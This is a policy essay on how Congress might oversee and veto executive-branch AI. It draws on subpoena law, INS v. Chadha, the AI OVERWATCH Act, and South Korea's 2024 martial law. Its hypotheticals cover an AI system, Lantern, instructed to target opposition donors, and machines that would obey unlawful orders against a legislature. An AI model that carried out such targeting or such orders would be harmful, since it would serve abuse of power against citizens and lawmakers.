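A subpoena to a supplier can still turn into a dispute with the president. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for the FBI's letters requesting its help with national security wiretaps. AT&T was willing to comply, but the Ford administration sued to stop it. The appeals court refused to rule for either branch and made them negotiate, and they eventually agreed that committee staff could inspect a sample. If the committee subpoenaed Lantern's supplier, the Justice Department would get early warning under Trump's November order on contractors and could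 bring the same kind of suit. That is another reason to start with records that are hard to call privileged.

### What a minority can demand

A committee chair from the president's party may never ask about Lantern. But under 5 U.S.C. § 2954, a 1928 law, any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five of the Senate's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, can request information from an agency on any matter within their committee's jurisdiction. Under the law, the agency "shall" provide it. Both committees oversee the whole government, so a request about Lantern would qualify.

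Courts have not settled whether members can sue to enforce this right. In 2017 Democrats on the House committee used the law to request records of Trump's lease of a government building for his Washington hotel. The agency refused, and they sued. A district judge dismissed the case, but in December 2020 the appeals court held that the refusal had injured the members personally and that they could sue. In 2023 the Supreme Court agreed to review that ruling, but the members then dropped their case. The Court vacated the ruling without deciding whether members can sue, so it is no longer binding.

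House members can also introduce a resolution of inquiry, which asks the president, or directs a department head, to supply facts. The committee that receives it has 14 legislative days to act. If it does not, any member can try to force a vote of the whole House. The executive faces no penalty for ignoring the resolution, but the majority has to vote in public on whether to seek the information. Majorities dislike such votes, and in April 2025, after Democrats had filed several resolutions, including one on Hegseth's group chat about air strikes, House Republicans passed a rule that stopped the 14-day clock until the end of September.

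A minority with a few allies in the majority party can do better by passing a law that requires disclosure. In September 2025 Representatives Thomas Massie, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, started a petition to force a vote on releasing the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, the late sex offender. By mid-November they had the 218 signatures they needed, and within a week the bill was law, giving the department 30 days to release the files. The department missed the deadline for many of them, and Democrats still complain of improper redactions, according to NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list*. Still, the law produced far more documents in a few months than the Fast and Furious suit did in its first two years. It worked because Epstein was famous and voters in both parties wanted the files. A secret ranking system might not attract the same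 attention.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the announcement reproduced in AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

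The White House has published few details. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* relies on press accounts of a charter that also names Vice President Vance and Hegseth as members. The group has 120 days to give Trump a report on subjects including cybersecurity and civil liberties. It will also consider whether AI laboratories should have to notify the government of security breaches. These accounts mention no requirement that the group notify Congress.

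Congress did not create the Force, so the Force has no statutory duties to any committee. But its four leaders all hold offices that require Senate confirmation, and committees can summon them, question them about their own agencies and cut their budgets. The White House could reply that they act as the president's advisers when they work for the Force. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in 1980 in a case about Henry Kissinger, who had been both Secretary of State and national security adviser for two years. It held that notes of the telephone calls he made as an adviser were not State Department records, so the public could not demand them under the Freedom of Information Act. That case did not involve Congress, but it suggests how the president's lawyers would argue.

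Two outsiders, the former AI adviser David Sacks and the former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, reportedly take part in the Force. A 1972 law requires many advisory committees with outside members to open their records, but courts have read it narrowly. In 2005 an appeals court held that the law did not cover Vice President Cheney's energy task force unless the outsiders had a vote or a veto. The Force's outsiders may not have either power.

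A committee would probably learn more by asking each agency what it did on the Force's instructions than by asking for the Force's own papers. The appropriations committees can also ask who is paying for the Force's staff and travel, because Congress's yearly spending laws have for decades barred several agencies from jointly financing an interagency group without specific approval in a statute. Congress would have to write the Force into law to give it a lasting duty to answer. It did this in 1976 for the White House's science office, whose director needs Senate confirmation and regularly testifies. Representative Lori Trahan has criticised the Force for lacking congressional authorisation, but Trump could veto a bill that supplied it.

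### Shortening the wait

Courts can decide a dispute over a president's secrets quickly. A prosecutor subpoenaed Nixon's tapes on April 18, 1974, and the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to surrender them 97 days later. The judges hurried because a criminal trial was waiting, and Congress could by law require courts to handle its own subpoenas with similar speed. In 2021 the House passed the Protecting Our Democracy Act, which would have sent these cases to three-judge courts, allowed direct appeals to the Supreme Court, and let judges fine officials personally. The Senate never voted on it. Faster rulings would in principle suit both branches, since courts would also reject bad subpoenas sooner, but presidents benefit from delay and have little reason to sign such a law.

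The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Subpoenas* (2019) lists other options, including an independent office to prosecute contempt and an automatic loss of funds after a contempt vote, but warns that some of them raise constitutional concerns. The Supreme Court may not accept prosecutors whom the president cannot direct. A funding cut-off triggered by one chamber's contempt vote is also a problem, because a single chamber normally cannot change the law by its own vote.

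A deadline written into the spending law would avoid that second problem. Congress could fund Lantern for a year on condition that, after March 1, no money may be spent on operating it unless the department has delivered its instructions and change history to named committees. Congress would not need to vote again, and delay would hurt the department instead of the committee. Someone would have to decide whether the delivery was complete. The GAO could report on it but could not order the cut-off, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the law. The condition would also work poorly for systems the country cannot do without. If an AI system guided missile defences, the Pentagon could miss the deadline, expecting that Congress would not let them be switched off.

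Government AI could also produce the records itself. Lawfare asks, without offering a design, whether agencies' systems could comply automatically with congressional subpoenas. One version might work like this:

1. The committee signs its subpoena with a digital key that the system can check, and specifies the types of record and the dates.
2. The system copies the matching entries, seals them and tells the agency what it has collected.
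3. The agency has ten days to ask a judge to withhold particular entries.
4. The system sends everything else to the committee on the eleventh day.

This design changes only what happens when nobody acts. Today the executive keeps the records until Congress wins a lawsuit, but here the executive would have to sue to keep them. A judge should decide whether a claim of privilege is sound, and the software never has to. For Lantern, the committee could have the day 60 instruction in less than two weeks.

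A chair could abuse this design to harass agencies or to obtain private information about rivals, since Lantern's log contains people's tax and travel histories. Anyone who stole the committee's key could use it to collect secrets. Congress could reduce both risks by limiting automatic delivery to instructions, version histories and permissions, which seldom contain personal data, and by requiring signatures from two members of the committee. If one signature had to come from the minority, though, the president's party could block every request.

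The agency would still run the computers, so an administrator could disable the feature. A committee clerk who received hourly hashes from the log would notice when they stopped, but the committee could then only write letters. The law should therefore treat a disabled system as a missed delivery and cut off its operating funds on the same date.

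## Rights to delay, refuse or withdraw permission

Suppose the Justice Department hands over Lantern's instructions, and most members of both chambers agree that the search of opposition donors must stop. Lantern can keep running, because no law gives Congress a vote on it. To stop it, legislators need an objection right, a legal power to delay, refuse or end an executive action. The simplest version would be a clause requiring a department to switch off any AI system that the House or the Senate votes against, but the Supreme Court ruled out such clauses in a 1983 case about an overstayed student visa.

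### Why a vote without the president has no force

Jagdish Rai Chadha, a Kenyan-born man with a British passport, came to the United States in 1966 to study. After his visa ran out, the government moved to deport him, but in June 1974 an immigration judge let him stay because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. The law at the time allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule such a decision. In December 1975, with only days left to use that power, the House overruled the decisions to let Chadha and five others stay, after a committee had reviewed 340 cases. Members voted without debate or a printed copy of the resolution, and individual votes were not recorded.

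In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices found the House's vote unconstitutional, six of them for a reason that applies to every clause of this kind. The Constitution requires both chambers to pass a bill and send it to the president before it can become law, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. The House's vote was legislative because it had "the purpose and effect of altering the legal rights, duties, and relations of persons" outside Congress, so it needed the Senate's agreement and had to go to the president, who could veto it. A vote by both chambers that never goes to the president has the same defect. James Madison worried in 1787 that Congress might avoid the veto by calling a law a "resolution" or a "vote", and the Constitutional Convention added a clause to prevent this.

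The US Constitution lets one chamber act alone in a few matters, such as impeachments, nominations and treaties. Decisions about software are not among them, even if the software does the work of a whole department. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of the National Assembly demands it. Americans would have to amend their Constitution to give Congress the same power over Lantern.

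Justice Byron White dissented. By then Congress had written legislative vetoes into about 200 laws, and he argued that it had given agencies broad powers because it could overturn their individual decisions. Without the veto, he thought, Congress would have to either write impossibly detailed laws or leave real lawmaking to the executive. Legislators who want to regulate government AI face the same dilemma, since they cannot foresee every choice an agency will make when it builds a system.

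The Court struck down the veto but left the Attorney General's power to suspend deportations in place. If judges did the same to an AI law, the executive would keep its permission without the limit. Congress can guard against this by stating in the law that the permission ends if a court removes the limit.

Some vetoes survive informally. Since 1983 Congress has written hundreds of clauses requiring agencies to get a committee's approval before moving money between programmes. Presidents declare these clauses invalid when they sign the bills, but agencies have usually asked anyway, because the same committee decides their next budget. A committee could use this custom to question an agency that wanted to shift money into a system like Lantern, though a president willing to anger the committee could ignore it.

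### What happens if Congress does nothing

Congress often fails to act even when most members want to, so the most important feature of an objection right is what happens to the AI system if no vote takes place.

| Design | What it takes to stop the system | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and waiting period | An ordinary law | The system starts when the wait ends |
| Joint resolution of disapproval | Both chambers, then the president's signature or two-thirds of each chamber | The system starts, or keeps running |
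| Funding ban | A law, usually part of a large spending bill | The agency keeps spending until its money runs out |
| Minority delay | An objection from one committee leader, or from a set number of members | The system starts |
| Expiry date | Nothing; its supporters must pass a renewal | The system stops on the date |
| Prior approval | Nothing; its supporters must pass a law to allow it | The system never starts |

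A waiting period gives legislators time but no new power. The Supreme Court mentioned it in 1983 as a lawful alternative, giving the example of new rules of evidence for federal courts. Congress passed a law in 1973 to postpone those rules just before they took effect, and later rewrote them. For AI, the length of the wait needs some care. If every new version of Lantern's model triggered a 30-day wait, and the supplier updated it every three months, the department would be using an outdated model a third of the time.

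A joint resolution of disapproval blocks an executive action if both chambers pass it and the president signs it, or if Congress overrides his veto. It can pass faster than an ordinary bill because the laws that provide for these resolutions usually prevent committees from holding them up indefinitely and a minority of senators from filibustering them. But a president will almost always veto a resolution against his own decision, so the method works better against a predecessor's decisions. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress cancelled one regulation in the first 20 years and then 16 in 2017 and 2018, nearly all from the Obama administration, with Trump's signature. This helps little with AI systems, because a new president can switch off his predecessor's systems without a resolution.

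The president can also veto a funding ban, but the ban is usually part of a spending bill that he needs. In June 1973 President Richard Nixon vetoed a bill that would have cut off money for bombing Cambodia, and the House failed to override him. Congress then attached the ban to other spending that he could not do without. Nixon accepted a cut-off date of August 15, and the bombing stopped that day. Lantern has no budget line of its own, so a ban would have to describe the activity rather than the product, for instance by forbidding any spending to select people for investigation based on their political donations.

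If permission to use a system expires on a fixed date, the people who want to keep using it must win a vote to renew it. Madison expected legislators to limit the duration of doubtful laws so that they would need renewal instead of repeal. The Patriot Act section used for the bulk collection of phone records was due to expire on June 1, 2015. The Senate's Republican leader wanted to renew it unchanged but could not get the votes. Senator Wyden and his allies had failed for years to end the collection, but now they only had to block a renewal. On June 2, Congress passed the law that ended the collection. An expiry clause avoids the problem in *Chadha* because the limit is part of a law that a president signed.

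### The votes in January 2027

If everyone votes, Congress needs 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators to override a veto. The president can protect his decision with the votes of either 146 representatives or 34 senators.

Under prior approval, by contrast, the president needs Congress to pass a law before he can act, so a majority against it in either chamber is enough to refuse him. In the Senate, 41 members are enough, because the filibuster rules require 60 votes to end debate on most bills. Congress could change this in the approval law by guaranteeing every proposal a quick vote by simple majority, as it has for trade agreements. Refusal in the Senate would then take half the votes.

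Democrats will hold 260 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate after the midterm elections, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Two House seats in Louisiana will be decided in runoffs on December 12, and Republicans are favoured in both.

| What Democrats want to do | Votes needed | Democrats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 Republicans must join |
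| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 Republicans must join |
| Refuse approval in the House | 218 | 260 | 42 Democrats can defect |
| Refuse approval in the Senate by a majority | 51 | 56 | 5 Democrats can defect |
| Refuse approval in the Senate by filibuster | 41 | 56 | 15 Democrats can defect |

The Democratic House majority described in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026) could not stop Lantern by disapproval unless at least 30 Republicans joined. If Lantern required prior approval, the same House could refuse it even if 42 Democrats supported it. Trump would also need 60 senators to approve it, including at least 16 Democrats.

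Smaller parties gain even more from prior approval. In the outgoing Senate, Democrats and their allies hold 47 seats. They could refuse any AI system that needed approval, but they would need 20 Republicans to override a veto. Republicans will have 44 seats from January, so they could do the same to a future Democratic president's systems.

### How disapproval has worked so far

Congress originally gave itself the power to end national emergencies and block arms sales by votes that did not need the president's signature. After *Chadha*, it switched to joint resolutions, which the president can veto, for emergencies in 1985 and for arms sales in 1986. In February 2019 Congress gave Trump $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border, far less than he wanted. He declared a national emergency so that he could take more from military construction funds. Both chambers voted twice that year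 to end the emergency, and he vetoed both resolutions.

| Resolution | House | Senate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen war, 2019 | 247–175 | 54–46 | Veto; the Senate's override failed, 53–45 |
| Border emergency, March 2019 | 245–182 | 59–41 | Veto; the House's override failed, 248–181 |
| Border emergency, September 2019 | 236–174 | 54–41 | Veto; the Senate's override failed, 53–36 |
| Arms sales to Gulf states, 2019 (first of three) | 238–190 | 53–45 | Veto; the Senate's override failed, 45–40 |
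| Hostilities with Iran, 2020 | 227–186 | 55–45 | Veto; the Senate's override failed, 49–44 |
| Hostilities with Iran, 2026 | Passed June 3 | 50–48 | Congress did not send it to the president |

The 2019 and 2020 resolutions all passed both chambers with some Republican votes, but none changed the law. Congress did override one of the ten vetoes of Trump's first term, on the yearly defence bill, which members of both parties wanted. Overrides are much rarer when the vote is a judgment on the president himself.

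The 2026 vote on Iran used an older method, the concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but the president never receives. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 still allows Congress to order troops out of hostilities this way. Four Republican senators helped pass the Iran resolution on June 23, almost four months into the war. It was the first time since 1973 that both chambers had used a concurrent resolution to direct a president to withdraw forces. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) presents it as the first such directive of any kind, but both chambers had already passed the joint resolutions on Yemen and Iran in the table.

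Because the president could not veto the measure, it probably had no legal force. Representative Gregory Meeks, who sponsored it, said it was binding, while officials including Secretary of State Marco Rubio said war powers resolutions are unconstitutional, according to East Idaho News' *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over war in Iran* (2026). The White House said the vote had "no significance" (ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026)). The question is unsettled because no court has ruled on this part of the 1973 law, according to legal experts cited in Khaleej Times' *US Senate passes war powers resolution to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump* (2026). But the reasoning in *Chadha* applies to that provision, so Congress could not safely rely on the same mechanism to check executive use of AI. If the sponsors had used a joint resolution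 instead, Trump could have vetoed it, and the Senate's 50 votes out of 98 would have been 16 short of an override.

Even so, Khaleej Times expected the public vote to put pressure on Trump not to resume the fighting if negotiations failed. The Senate did not keep up that pressure in September, when it rejected another Iran resolution, although the measure won one new Republican vote (CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*).

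Khawam (2026) points out in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval against arms sales since the 1970s, and that none has blocked a sale. He considers the formal vote a backstop and finds that Congress has its real influence earlier, during a private review that usually lasts 20 to 40 days. The chair or the senior minority member of a responsible committee can place a "hold" during that review, and the State Department then usually waits and negotiates.

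In June 2018 Senator Bob Menendez, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, put a hold on a sale of guided bombs to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose aircraft had been killing civilians in Yemen. He delayed the sale for almost a year, which is more than majorities in both chambers achieved with their 2019 resolutions. In May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo ended the delay by declaring an emergency, which let him skip the review for 22 sales worth about $8 billion.

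A hold is only a custom, and an administration can ignore it. In February 2025 the State Department went ahead with a sale of more than $8 billion in weapons to Israel despite Meeks's hold. Members can also abuse holds, because they place them in private and don't have to explain them. In 2024 a jury convicted Menendez of taking bribes, some of them for helping Egypt get American military aid.

Congress could try to turn the custom into law for AI, for example by letting the senior minority member of a committee delay a new system for 60 days. That would probably fail in court, because one legislator's objection would change an agency's legal duties, which even a whole chamber cannot do alone. A safer law would impose the same 60-day wait on every new high-risk system and let any member force a vote during it. It would be safer because the wait would come from the law itself and the forced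 vote would bind only Congress. A minority would gain time and a public debate but could not choose which systems to delay.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress is close to applying the arms-sale model to AI chips. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, after Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), compares the chips to weapons, whose foreign sales Congress has reviewed since 1976. The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026.

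In that version, the Commerce Department must notify two committees at least 30 days before it licenses a sale of H200s or similar chips to China, Russia, Iran or another listed country. The wait is 60 days during the summer recess. The department can then issue the licence unless Congress passes a joint resolution to block the sale.

Thirty days is very little time for this. The president can keep a resolution for ten days, not counting Sundays, before vetoing it. Both chambers would therefore have to pass it within about 18 days of the notice for an override to be possible before the licence is due, and most members would learn of the sale only during those 18 days. Supporters would then need the 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. They might get those votes on chips for China, given the vote in Mast's committee. A dispute over the president's use of AI against his opponents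 would divide the parties far more.

The same bill contains a much stronger rule for the most powerful chips, such as the best of Nvidia's Blackwell line. The department must refuse those licences, with no waiver, so a president who wanted to allow their sale would have to persuade Congress to change the law. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, went further in a bill of August 2025. According to congress.wiki, it would require a security review and Congress's prior approval, through a new joint resolution, for each shipment of advanced chips to China, with narrow exceptions.

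David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, publicly agreed with a post that called Mast's bill an attack on the president's authority. Khawam rejects the constitutional part of this complaint. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and presidents control exports only because Congress has let them. No court has struck down the review of arms sales since it took its present form.

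The White House later proposed additions to the bill without endorsing it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). By early December, party leaders and the last committee chair whose consent they needed had agreed to include it in the final defence bill with few changes, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Nobody had published the final text, and the defence bill had not passed. A similar measure had reached this stage the year before, but Congress dropped it after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House.

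The Act limits what the government allows companies to sell abroad. It would not cover an agency's own use of AI at home, but a legislator could adapt its text to Lantern by replacing "license" with "deployment" and the list of countries with a list of functions. The department would then send its notice, wait 30 days and start work unless two-thirds of both chambers objected.

### Protected Use Cases

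O'Keefe wants the opposite default. His example of what Congress should worry about closely resembles Lantern, except that the system would also draw on purchased data and camera footage, obtain warrants and recommend prosecutions. His plan has seven steps:

1. Congress lists the Protected Use Cases, the government functions in which abuse would do most harm and later remedies would help least. He suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country.
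2. It bans AI from those functions unless a statute allows it. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 already bans soldiers from enforcing domestic law in the same way.
3. It approves some classes of AI in advance, such as narrow tools that do one job, and it lets agencies build and test any system.
4. An agency develops a prototype with money that Congress provides, briefs the committees and asks them which tests they want.
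5. The president sends Congress a proposal that describes the system, its test results, its safeguards and its permitted users.
6. The two branches negotiate, and Congress passes a law that allows this system on stated conditions. The ban stays in force for every other system.
7. Officials who wilfully break the ban face civil and criminal penalties, and so do suppliers who wilfully help them.

Congress has more leverage in this negotiation than it has with disapproval, because if the president vetoes an approval over its conditions, the ban remains. Congress can therefore demand a query log, an expiry date or a rule that any breach cancels the approval. For Lantern, it could list the only criteria the department may use to choose people. The supplier's new model on day 30 would be lawful if the statute permitted updates, but the instruction on day 60 to search only opposition donors would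 be a crime.

O'Keefe would exempt narrow AI because it is unlikely to replace enough civil servants to disrupt the government's internal checks. But a program that only scores tax returns could be used to target donors just as well as a general-purpose model could. Congress should base exemptions on what a tool does to people, and should not exempt tools that select suspects.

The exemption for testing could also become a loophole, if the department ran Lantern for years as a "pilot". O'Keefe thinks careful drafting can prevent this. For example, a rule could bar anyone from opening an investigation because of a test result. The penalties may be weaker than they look. He models them on the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money Congress has not provided, and prosecutors have apparently never convicted anyone under that law.

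The plan must also become law, and Trump would probably veto it. Congress would then need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. The same requirement makes disapproval so weak, but here Congress would have to meet it only once. It could improve its chances by having the ban take effect on January 20, 2029, because members of both parties would then be voting on the next president's powers without knowing who that president would be.

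### Gridlock and lost speed

Congress has tried prior approval on a large scale, and it went badly. The opinion in *Chadha* recounts that in 1948 Congress required both chambers to approve every suspended deportation, of which there were thousands a year. Within about a year the House Judiciary Committee reported that the rule was "not workable", and in 1952 Congress replaced it with the veto later used against Chadha.

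Government AI could produce a similar flood if the list of protected functions were long. If one in 20 of the 1,700 AI uses in the civilian agencies' 2024 inventories needed approval, Congress would have to pass 85 laws. It passed only 274 laws on all subjects in 2023 and 2024 combined. Congress could put the year's proposals into one bill, as it does with defence programmes, and let members vote to remove any of them. It could also approve a type of system once and let several agencies use it under the same conditions.

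The more serious worry is that the opposition would refuse every system, even good ones, to deny the president a success. O'Keefe calls such concerns reasonable but thinks automating the executive without closer oversight would be worse. He adds that early Congresses set even the number of soldiers and their daily rations. That precedent shows that detailed control is constitutional, but those Congresses ran a tiny government, so it doesn't show that today's Congress could manage it.

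Refusal leaves an agency with the methods it has now. If Congress never approved Lantern, human investigators would go on finding suspects as they do today. The disadvantages of refusal would grow over time as criminals adopted AI and agencies lost the staff who knew the older methods, so a law should at least guarantee each proposal a vote by a fixed date. This would prevent a committee chair from ignoring a proposal, and Congress could still keep the 60-vote requirement for approval.

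Requiring Congress to approve a military system before deployment would not slow the system afterward, so Congress would not have to vote during an emergency such as Rozenshtein's 3:47 a.m. counterattack. But if an enemy changed its drones every few weeks, American commanders would need to change their software just as often, and Congress would have to permit such changes in advance within set limits. The need for speed would affect Senator Gillibrand's bill, which would require Congress to approve fully autonomous weapons, more than O'Keefe's list, whose only military item is deployment at home.

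Germany has a much broader rule. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 1994 that the Bundestag must approve armed deployments abroad before they begin. Under a 2005 law, the government can use a shorter procedure for small missions, which go ahead unless a parliamentary group or 5 percent of members ask for a full vote within seven days. Germany has sent troops to Afghanistan, Mali and elsewhere under the approval requirement. It fights far less than the United States does, and usually alongside allies, so its experience cannot settle whether such a rule would work for the United States. It does show that a modern army can operate with prior approval and that a small minority of legislators can have a legal right to a debate.

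### The commander in chief and emergencies

The Constitution makes the president commander in chief of the armed forces, and his lawyers could argue that Congress may not tell him which tools to use in a war. Trump made a political version of this argument when he complained that the Iran resolution limited his war powers "right in the middle of my final negotiations", as NPR's *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war* (2026) reports.

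The Constitution also gives Congress the power to fund the armed forces and to make rules for them. In *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills to keep production going during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. That power can still be enough, as in 2015, when the Court let the president disregard a passport law because it interfered with his power to recognise foreign governments.

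Courts might well strike down a law that forbade a general to use a working defence system during an attack. A law about which AI the Justice Department may use to pick suspects has little to do with military command, so the president's lawyers would need another argument against it. Domestic uses of the military fall in between, but Congress has restricted those since 1878. The constitutional objection is therefore weakest for domestic uses of AI, which are also the uses a president's opponents have most reason to fear.

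Emergency exceptions are a greater danger to prior approval, because no legislature will pass an approval requirement without one. Pompeo's 22 arms sales show how an administration can use an exception to escape a review that is going against it. Both parties have used the emergency exception, and the Biden administration did so twice in December 2023 to send ammunition to Israel without the usual review. The arms export law requires the executive to explain the emergency, but the sale then goes ahead unless Congress blocks it, and Congress has never blocked one.

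An AI law could make the emergency permission temporary. The president could deploy an unapproved system at once if he told Congress why, but he would have to switch it off after, say, 21 days unless Congress had approved it by then. Similarly, German law lets the government send troops without prior approval when danger is imminent, but it must then ask the Bundestag for approval and bring the troops home if members refuse.

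The War Powers Resolution already sets such a time limit for American forces, requiring presidents to withdraw them from hostilities after 60 days if Congress has not authorised the action. Presidents have found a way around it. In the war with Iran, which began on February 28, the administration maintains that hostilities ended in early April, before the 60 days were up, although it lifted its naval blockade of Iranian ports only later, under an interim deal. An AI law should therefore count its time limit from an event that nobody can redefine, such as the first entry in a system's log, and should forbid the president to declare the same emergency again when the limit expires.

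Temporary permission does little to control an action that is over in minutes. In 2015 Germany's Constitutional Court held that the government did not need approval for a brief evacuation from Libya that had ended before the Bundestag could vote, although it had to report on it afterwards. An AI system that can break into a foreign network in three minutes would always finish before a legislature could vote. Congress should therefore require approval of such systems themselves, with no emergency exception, and should set the conditions for using them before they are needed.

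### A majority that approves everything

From January 2025 Trump's Republican Party controlled both chambers of Congress and might have approved Lantern in an afternoon. The department could then have told judges and reporters that Congress had authorised it. If legislators approved a proposal without reading it, the president would be better off than if no approval were required.

The filibuster is the main protection in that situation, because 41 senators can demand changes before they let an approval pass. But it is a Senate rule, and a simple majority can abolish it. Even without it, the president would have to put the system's purpose and limits in writing to get Congress's approval. The official who gave the day 60 instruction could not claim that Congress had agreed to it unless members had openly voted to search only their opponents' donors.

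Permission can also remain in force after the majority that gave it has gone. Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorised force against those responsible, with one vote against in the House and none in the Senate. The law has no expiry date, and presidents have relied on it ever since to use force in several countries and against groups that did not exist in 2001. American troops first withdrew from Iraq in 2011, but Congress did not repeal its 2002 authorisation for the war there until December 2025.

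Every approval of an AI system in a protected function should therefore expire on a fixed date, ideally about six months after a new Congress first meets. If the outgoing Republican Congress had approved Lantern on those terms this autumn, the approval would expire in July 2027. The new House could then let it lapse without a vote, and Trump would have nothing to veto.

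## Getting an objection obeyed

If the House let Lantern's approval lapse in July 2027, the system would keep running on the Justice Department's servers until an administrator shut it down. Agents would also have to stop opening investigations from its list. If the Attorney General told them all to carry on, they would have to disobey him. Every vote in a legislature depends on people like these. In December 2024, South Korea's president ordered soldiers and police to stop the legislature from voting. AI played no part, so the case shows what difference human soldiers and police make when a president and a legislature give them opposite instructions.

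### Six hours in Seoul

President Yoon Suk Yeol's opponents controlled the National Assembly. He accused them of "anti-state" activities and declared martial law on live television, the first declaration in 44 years. Article 77 of the constitution requires the president to notify the Assembly without delay. If a majority of all its members then asks him to lift martial law, he "shall comply", in the translation published by the Asia Pacific Forum. The Assembly had 300 members, so Yoon could prevent a valid request by keeping 150 of them out of the chamber.

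| Time | What happened on December 3–4, 2024 |
|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law |
| 22:30 | Defence Minister Kim Yong-hyun gives senior commanders their orders and threatens to punish anyone who disobeys |
| About 23:25 | The military publishes a decree banning all political activity, including the Assembly's |
| Before midnight | Police seal the gates, some lawmakers climb the walls, and helicopters land special forces in the grounds |
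| 00:36 | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| 00:48 | The Assembly opens its session |
| 00:50 | Yoon and Kim order two commanders to break into the chamber and drag the lawmakers out |
| 01:02 | The Assembly votes to demand an end to martial law |
| 01:11 | Troops begin to withdraw |
| 04:26 | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law |
| 04:30 | The Cabinet approves |

All 190 members present voted for the motion (Library of Congress, 2024). It is less clear whether their vote ended martial law by itself. The Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court* reports that in 1955 the country's highest court held that a demand to end martial law has no effect until the president acts on it. The constitution did not contain the rule until 1962, so the old ruling may no longer apply, but a statute still requires the Cabinet to deliberate before martial law ends. Even so, the soldiers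 began leaving nine minutes after the vote, more than three hours before Yoon gave in. Prosecutors say that in the meantime he told a commander to keep going, because he could declare martial law a second or third time.

### Who refused, who stalled and who obeyed

The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office in April 2025. Hong notes in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the 114-page ruling sets out the facts in detail. The court found that Yoon had told the army's special warfare commander to break down the doors because the lawmakers did not seem to have a quorum yet. It credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police, according to *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, a translation of the verdict.

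According to witnesses, an officer responsible for Seoul's restricted airspace held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him their purpose. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that his general told him to bring the lawmakers out. He told the troops following him not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands. Kim Hyung-ki, a special forces battalion commander, testified that he received a similar order and did not pass it on to his men. Witnesses also said that troops on their way to seize the election commission's servers drove slowly and stopped at rest areas. Some commanders refused orders, as Forethought writes, but many more people seem to have stalled. Some of the witnesses were themselves under investigation and had reason to stress their reluctance.

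Other people obeyed Yoon. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, said he had ignored a request to track down politicians for arrest, but he did order the blockade of the Assembly after Yoon telephoned him. According to Newsday, the Constitutional Court later removed him too for carrying out orders he clearly knew were unlawful. In January 2025, the president's bodyguards barricaded his residence against investigators who had a warrant for his arrest. When the investigators came back 12 days later, most of the guards stood aside. The Supreme Court later upheld Yoon's seven-year sentence for obstructing arrest, according to the Korea Herald.

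The main criminal case is still open. A district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection, and an appeals court will rule on January 26, 2027 (The Korea Times, *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*, 2026). Kim, the defence minister, received 30 years, and the interior minister received seven for ordering power and water cuts (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Seoul High Court assigns appeals by Yoon, others over martial law rulings*, 2026). On November 19 the Supreme Court called the martial law declaration unconstitutional and illegal, but sent part of the former prime minister's case back for another hearing (Anews, *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence*, 2026).

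South Korean soldiers had obeyed orders in May 1980, when they killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands, while putting down an uprising in the city of Gwangju.

### The same night with obedient machines

Suppose Yoon had commanded drones and robots that carried out every order he gave. Without the argument over airspace, they would have reached the Assembly shortly after 23:00, when far fewer members were inside. They would have guarded the walls as well as the gates. If enough lawmakers had still got in, the 00:50 order would have sent machines through the chamber doors 12 minutes before the vote. If the vote had gone ahead, the machines would have stayed until Yoon told them to leave. Any one of these changes might have defeated the Assembly.

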